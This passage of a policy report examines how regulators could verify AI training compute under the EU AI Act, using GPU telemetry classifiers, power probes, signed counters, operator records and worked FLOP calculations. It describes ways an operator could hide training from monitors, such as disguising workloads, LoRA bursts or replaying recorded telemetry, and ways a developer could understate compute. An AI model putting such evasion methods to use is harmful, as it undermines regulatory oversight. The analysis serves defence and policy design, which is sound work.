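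Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs but also wrongly flagged 3.1% of other runs. If an operator had 2,000 inference jobs and 10 training jobs, the classifier would flag about 60 inference jobs and nearly all the training jobs, so about six out of seven alarms would be false. Looking only at jobs that use thousands of chips would remove most of the false alarms.

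Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier. They devised 20 kinds of disguise, such as imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing training with inference, and tested each on a classifier trained on the other 19. Average accuracy was 92.2%. In the hardest case, the program used a method called LoRA to train a small add-on to a finished model in short bursts between long stretches of inference. Because LoRA changes so few parameters, it is a poor way to pre-train a large model, so this weakness matters more for hidden fine-tuning than for hidden pre-training.

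Four of the disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests also slowed training, by between 28% and 69%. If a large run slowed by as much, the developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours and would have to explain those hours as something else.

### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's result assumes that the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable when a cloud company is monitoring a customer, because the customer controls its own programs but not the machine they run on. But when a regulator is monitoring the operator, the operator's own software collects and reports the readings. The operator could record a week of readings from ordinary inference and replay them while the chips train a model. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would enable it to detect this.

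In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy. They look for signs of use in timing and memory behaviour, without relying on the manufacturer's counters. These signs indicate that a GPU is busy, but not how many operations it performs.

Gargiulo and Kulp's approach instead gives the regulator control of the measuring device. They clamped a coil around the power cables of an H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. Training can be recognized mainly by brief, periodic drops in power draw, which occur when the chip updates the model's parameters and mostly waits for memory. An operator without access to the device can't edit these readings, so to hide training it would have to change the workload itself.

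The disadvantage is that someone has to install and guard the probes, probably with a continuous presence on site. A regulator wouldn't need a probe on every GPU. If a hidden run used 3,250 of an operator's 20,000 GPUs, 20 probes placed on GPUs at random would have a 97% chance of at least one being on a GPU used in the run. That assumes the operator can't see where the probes are and keep the run away from them. The method also hasn't been tested on more than one GPU.

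### Stronger evidence and how ready it is

With signed telemetry, the chip would sign each reading with a secret key built in during manufacture, so the regulator could detect any later change. The H100 already has such a key and uses it to prove that it is running approved low-level software. Ansari concludes that using this technology against a determined operator still requires research, and reported in April 2026 that it didn't yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs. Signatures also wouldn't reveal whether the operator had withheld readings from some of its chips.

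Repeating part of a training run tests the developer's description of it. The developer saves checkpoints and logs which data the model processed between them. A verifier picks a few segments, repeats the training and checks that it arrives at the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 70,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Re-running could expose a false parameter count or token count, but not a run that the developer never declared. The verifier needs the model and its data, so one proposal is to do the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that three included re-running. Ansari considers the underlying protocols to be at the research stage.

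Counters on the chip could replace estimates of utilisation. According to Ansari, H100s already count floating-point operations, but these counters are meant for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. He considers them the cheapest option and the weakest against a dishonest operator, and would use them where operators cooperate. A stronger design uses a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four years to deploy it widely enough.

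Even a perfect counter would include recomputation and other work that the Commission excludes, and it wouldn't show which model the operations trained. The sealed processor could link operations to a model by issuing a receipt for each job. The receipt would contain short digital fingerprints of the model's parameters before and after the job, and the number of operations in between. The first fingerprint on each receipt would match the last one on the previous receipt, wherever the jobs ran, so anyone with the receipts could add up the operations behind a finished model. The proposals Ansari reviews include signed operation counts and parameter fingerprints, but no working system. Private synthetic data would need receipts of its own, because generating it doesn't change the parameters of the model it will train.

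Ansari argues that hardware of this kind should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference must leave traces but need not be impossible. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

### Confidentiality, burden and reach

Developers could object that detailed measurements reveal their secrets. This is a valid concern for physical probes, because Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the designs and parameters of neural networks from similar signals. Recording less would reduce the risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the samples. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings contain no code, parameters or data. Total GPU-hours by chip type reveal even less, although competitors would still like to know them.

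The burden depends on the kind of evidence. Cloud companies already collect billing and usage data, and Heim and colleagues expect very few customers to rent enough chips to matter. Reading a GPU's standard counters doesn't measurably slow it down. More detailed profiling can be impractical. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring scheme that increases a program's running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. Probes and inspections also require staff, which regulators may not have.

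Records held abroad are harder for a European regulator to check. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so compulsory checks on their operators would need either foreign governments' cooperation or an attempt to enforce European law abroad. They suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This would work across borders because the developer is the operator's customer. But a developer with something to hide could decline to take part, and one that owns its data centre could offer only its own records.

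## How could operator records be used in a threshold report?

A threshold report has to combine the hours and chip types in the operators' records with facts that only the developer has, such as the number format, the utilisation and the purpose of each job. The example below is invented and uses a model close to the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because each of these facts can change the outcome there.

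### A worked example

A developer trains a language model with 120 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The 6PD formula gives the compute for pre-training:

6 × (120 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure is 14% below the threshold. Adding 7% for attention, as for Llama 3.1 405B, would raise it to 9.2 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

The developer pre-trained the model at two sites, in 16-bit arithmetic. Site A's records show 4,096 H100s held for 1,200 hours, or 4,915,200 GPU-hours. The developer spent 10% of these on branches that it abandoned and doesn't count, which leaves 4,423,680. Site B's records show 2,048 A100s held for 1,000 hours, and all 2,048,000 GPU-hours count. At peak, the chips could have performed:

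Site A: 4,423,680 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Site B: 2,048,000 × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹² ≈ 0.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Together: about 1.81 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two sites would have performed 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% utilisation, 7.2 × 10²⁴ at 40%, and 1.08 × 10²⁵ at 60%. The total passes the threshold at about 55% utilisation, which is high but within the usual range. The hours and chip types alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the model passed the threshold.

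Both estimates so far leave out a third operator. At site C, the developer used H100s for 500,000 hours of reinforcement learning at 30% utilisation, and for 1.2 million hours of generating private synthetic data at 25%:

Reinforcement learning: 500,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Synthetic data: 1,200,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.25 ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Adding these to the 6PD figure gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model is over the threshold. Site C supplied only 16% of the operations, but without its records a regulator could wrongly place the model under the threshold, even after checking every hour at sites A and B and finding no error.

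None of these figures is exact. The table gives a plausible range for each, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Step | Central figure | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, from 6PD | 8.64 | 8.6–9.2 | attention adds up to 7% |
| Pre-training, from hours alone | none | 3.6–10.8 | utilisation between 20% and 60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.36–0.71 | utilisation between 20% and 40% |
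| Synthetic data | 1.07 | 0.64–1.5 | utilisation between 15% and 35% |
| Total, using 6PD for pre-training | 10.2 | 9.6–11.5 | all the low ends, or all the high ends, together |

Both ends of the final range are within 12% of the central figure, inside the 30% margin the European Commission allows, but they are on opposite sides of the threshold. If site C's true compute were 15% lower, the total would fall to 10²⁵. The synthetic data contributes the widest range to the total, and developers probably measure its utilisation least carefully.

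Rounding hides the problem. To two significant figures the developer would report 1.0 × 10²⁵, which could stand for a total slightly above the threshold or slightly below it. (The fact that the developer had notified at all would be the only clue.)

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response filed in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop its draft requirement to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The response argued that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data, and that isolating the compute behind the portion that does is technically infeasible. Without synthetic data, the example total is 9.2 × 10²⁴ and the developer need not notify.

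The Commission kept the requirement. Compute used to generate discarded samples also counts, so all 1.2 million hours are included even if the model trained on only a tenth of the output. The objection is stronger when the machines that generated the samples were also serving customers.

### What the report should contain

Suppose the developer also measured utilisation from the chips' own counters and averaged it over the counted hours, with 43% at site A and 35% at site B. It could then set out the whole hardware-based estimate in four lines:

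| Operator and phase | Chip | Recorded GPU-hours | Counted GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pre-training | H100 SXM | 4,915,200 | 4,423,680 | 43% | 6.77 |
| B, pre-training | A100 | 2,048,000 | 2,048,000 | 35% | 0.81 |
| C, reinforcement learning | H100 SXM | 500,000 | 500,000 | 30% | 0.53 |
| C, synthetic data | H100 SXM | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 25% | 1.07 |
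| Total | | 8,663,200 | 8,171,680 | | 9.18 |

This total is below the threshold, but using 6PD for pre-training gives a total above it. The Commission accepts either method, so the developer could pick the one that gives it the legal class it prefers, provided it could honestly call the result its best judgement.

For a regulator to follow the calculation and see where it might fail, the report needs at least:

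- GPU-hours by operator, chip version and phase, with recorded and counted hours in separate columns;
- the number format and the peak performance used for each line;
- the source of each utilisation figure (measured on the chip, calculated from token counts, or assumed) and the hours it covers;
- every exclusion in hours, with the reason, here 491,520 GPU-hours for abandoned branches;
- any operator whose records are missing, and what the developer used instead;
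- a range for the total, and the second estimate if there is one;
- who keeps the job records behind each line, and until when.

Erben and colleagues' shorter list of documents for regulators covers the allocation of chips to each training phase, the utilisation achieved, the method and its assumptions, the duration, and the model's design. They would also like developers to write out a formula for each phase and link it to the supporting documents. Their list doesn't include operators' names, a ledger of exclusions or a requirement to keep the underlying records. In the example, without operators' names in the report, the regulator couldn't easily notice that site C was missing.

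On the Commission's documentation form, developers report hardware days by chip type, without a breakdown by operator or phase. If the developer included all the counted hours and rounded them to one significant figure, as the form permits, it would enter 3 × 10⁵ H100 days and 9 × 10⁴ A100 days. At peak throughput, those figures correspond to 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 2.4 × 10²⁵ for the unrounded hours.

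Before training, the developer can only give plans for most of these lines. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest filing once when the developer has settled its chip allocation, again in more detail after training, and a third time when the model is final. The first filing would give expected utilisation based on small trial runs, an assumed rate of hardware failures, and the shortest and longest planned duration. An operator could confirm only that the developer had reserved the machines at that stage, but its usage records can support the second filing.

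### Totals, job records and chip logs

Erben and colleagues prefer totals and averages to logs of individual chips, which can be very large. In the example, one reading per chip per minute at site A would produce about 295 million readings.

A regulator can't sample totals or check them for jobs that appear twice. Multiplying averages together can also give the wrong result. If a site ran 4,096 GPUs at 50% utilisation for half the time and 2,048 at 30% for the other half, multiplying the average number of GPUs by the average utilisation would understate the compute by about 8%. Weighting the utilisation by GPU-hours avoids this error.

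Job records are a good compromise. With a three-day limit on jobs, site A's run would leave at least 17 job records and site B's at least 14. A developer could submit the totals and, at almost no cost, keep this short list of jobs for as long as it keeps its documentation. It would produce chip readings only for a few periods that the regulator picked, though it would have to keep all its readings until then.

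### Averaging the two estimates

In the annex to their study, Erben and colleagues propose taking the harmonic mean of the two methods' estimates when they disagree. They expect this to give a more robust figure. The harmonic mean of two estimates a and b is 2ab ÷ (a + b).

The two estimates for pre-training are 7.58 × 10²⁴ from the machines and 8.64 × 10²⁴ from 6PD, and their harmonic mean is 8.07 × 10²⁴. Adding site C's work brings the total to 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The geometric mean and the ordinary average give almost the same result because the two estimates are close, so the choice of average matters less here than the decision to average at all.

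The choice of average matters when the estimates are far apart, because the harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller estimate. Suppose a developer's machine records correctly show 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer omits most of its tokens and gets 5.5 × 10²⁴ from 6PD. The harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10²⁴, so the developer would not have to notify. The geometric mean is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which would require notification. The two estimates differ by a factor of about five, which is within Erben and colleagues' tenfold limit.

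The same property helps a developer that has overcounted by mistake. If software triples one estimate, as NVIDIA's did for one job, the harmonic mean is 1.5 times the true figure and the ordinary average is twice it. But a regulator mainly worried about underreporting shouldn't adopt a rule that favours the smaller number. It would learn more by requiring both estimates and an explanation of the gap. The developer would have to notify the regulator if either estimate exceeds the threshold, unless it can show that the higher one is wrong.

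### A ready-made meter for fine-tuning

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud company, publicises a tool for a narrower task, tracking the operations used to fine-tune a language model. Khodjaev's *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI* shows customers how to set up this open-source toolkit, the Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter, on SageMaker AI, the company's service for building models. Customers set one configuration flag to determine their compliance status, and can generate what AWS calls "audit-ready documentation".

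The tool is for companies that modify somebody else's model and need to know whether they have become its provider. The post describes the test as a one-third rule but also mentions a "30% threshold", which would be slightly stricter than the Commission's third. The test compares the compute used for fine-tuning with the original model's compute, so a customer who meters the fine-tuning still has to find a figure for the original model.

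AWS runs the machines, but the customer sets up the meter for its own training, so the output is closer to a training log than to an operator's record. An auditor would still want the billing records to confirm the hours. The developer in the example would also need a method that covered pre-training at two sites and work at a third.

### Accelerator-hours as an early trigger

A law could make limited use of operators' records by requiring a developer to explain itself once it has held a certain number of accelerator-hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar approach for export controls, limiting audits of cloud companies to customers that use more than a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter, in places with a high risk of prohibited uses. They don't propose a number. For a related check on customers' declared business, they suggest reviewing the limit periodically or tying it to a known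 quantity, such as the amount of compute produced each year, so that it doesn't catch too many customers.

A trigger meant to catch every 10²⁵ FLOP training run on H100s would have to be set at 1.4 million H100-hours, the time such a run would take at full 8-bit peak throughput. At a more typical 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same number of hours produces only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. A company serving customers from 1,000 H100s would reach the trigger about every two months without training anything. Most alerts would therefore be false, which is tolerable if the regulator only writes to ask how the chips were used.

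A quarterly count would also miss slow runs. A developer with 600 H100s would stay under 1.4 million GPU-hours every quarter but could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 53% utilisation. Such a run would be unusual, since Erben and colleagues say large runs normally last two to four months. A rolling twelve-month total would catch it but would also produce more false alerts.

The main advantage of operator records is that they could alert a regulator before training starts. According to Erben and colleagues, developers plan their infrastructure three to twelve months before training. At that point they know the maximum compute they could have, but are still very uncertain how much they will use. Site A's operator would have a record of the reservation for 4,096 H100s before the run started, and that reservation is three and a half times the trigger. A regulator could then ask the developer for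 its forecast. Under the AI Act, the regulator has to wait for the developer to notify it, unless it already has a reason to ask.

### Records as corroboration

Operators' records could also provide a check on the developer's own total. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify such totals.

In the example, 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the counted hours at sites A and B implies a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 48%, but the chips' own counters averaged 42%. A regulator should notice that the chip readings are below the MFU, because recomputation pushes them above it.

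One explanation is that the chip readings are too low, perhaps because gaps in the telemetry were averaged in as zeros. The readings are about 12% below the implied MFU, which is at the upper end of the differences NVIDIA found among its large jobs. Another explanation is that the developer counted too few hours. If the 10% of site A's time that it attributed to abandoned branches did contribute to the model, the hardware-based estimate for pre-training would be 8.3 × 10²⁴, 4% below 6PD. The regulator could then ask which checkpoints the jobs on those branches saved and whether any later job loaded them.

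A regulator could use operator records to raise a specific question about a developer's reported compute total without seeing the model or its data. It would need the hours recorded by the operators, the developer's total and chip readings that nobody had falsified. It still couldn't detect a site that the developer never mentioned.

### Records as primary evidence

If a developer refuses to answer, or files a figure that the regulator doesn't believe, the regulator might want to decide the case from the operators' records. For 16-bit training on H100s, a total below 2.8 million hours would clear the developer. A total above 14 million would be strong evidence that it had crossed the threshold, provided all the hours went into one model. Between those figures, the regulator couldn't tell from the hours alone whether the developer had crossed it.

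The example falls in between. An A100-hour is worth 0.32 H100-hours when weighted by peak performance, so the counted hours at all three sites total about 6.8 million H100-hours.

A law could fill the gap with a default utilisation that the developer may challenge. The example comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% and 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so the default would decide its class. A high default would work better than a realistic one because it would give developers with low utilisation a reason to produce their measurements, whereas a low default would let developers with high utilisation withhold theirs. The burden would be heaviest on small developers that had never measured their utilisation.

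The AI Act would need amending before a threshold could be based on accelerator-hours from operators' records, because its presumption depends on the number of operations and the Commission can't demand those records. The Commission can designate a model below the current threshold because of its capabilities or impact, but accelerator-hours would be weak evidence of either.

### A threshold in accelerator-hours

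Lawmakers could go further and replace the FLOP threshold with one in hours. Operators already record hours, and an auditor can compare them with an invoice without learning the size of the model or its dataset. Nobody would have to measure utilisation or work out which peak applies. In its response to the draft guidelines, industry complained that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, which makes figures from different companies hard to compare. Counting hours would remove much of that difficulty.

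The main objection to a limit set in chip-hours is that some chips do more computation per hour than others. At 40% utilisation, 7 million hours corresponds to 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s but only 3.1 × 10²⁴ on A100s. Developers with the newest chips could therefore train the largest models before reaching the limit. Lawmakers would have to lower the limit with each new generation of chips to keep it at the same amount of compute.

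An hours threshold also penalises inefficiency. Pre-training the example's model entirely on H100s would take 4.0 million hours at 60% utilisation and 12.1 million at 20%. The model would be the same, but only the less efficient developer, probably the one with fewer engineers, would exceed 7 million hours.

Thresholds based on the cost of training have similar problems. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about $7 million, which works out to roughly a dollar per H100-hour at 40% utilisation. A cost threshold would need regular adjustment because the amount of compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, or 4.5 over five years. Erben and colleagues consider such a threshold feasible but see little advantage in it. A threshold based on hours would at least avoid arguments over prices and over which salaries to include.

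Lawmakers could account for differences between chips by weighting each chip's hours by its peak performance. Site B's 2,048,000 A100-hours would then count as about 646,000 H100-equivalent hours. Multiplying the project's total H100-equivalent hours by an H100's peak performance gives the most operations its chips could have performed in that time, which is the hardware-based FLOP calculation without the adjustment for utilisation.

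Leaving out utilisation would make reporting easier, because operators can supply the other three terms but often can't supply that one. The measure would still penalise inefficient training, however, and the rule would have to specify a number format. If it always used the 16-bit peak, a developer training in 8 bits could perform up to twice as many operations for the same normalised hours. Weighting the hours by measured utilisation and the actual format would solve both problems, but would turn the measure into a FLOP count in different units.

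Normalised hours wouldn't settle which work counts, either. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 7.02 million H100-equivalent hours. The example has 7.26 million recorded hours, which is above that limit. Excluding the time at site A that the developer says it spent on abandoned branches leaves 6.77 million counted hours, which is below it.
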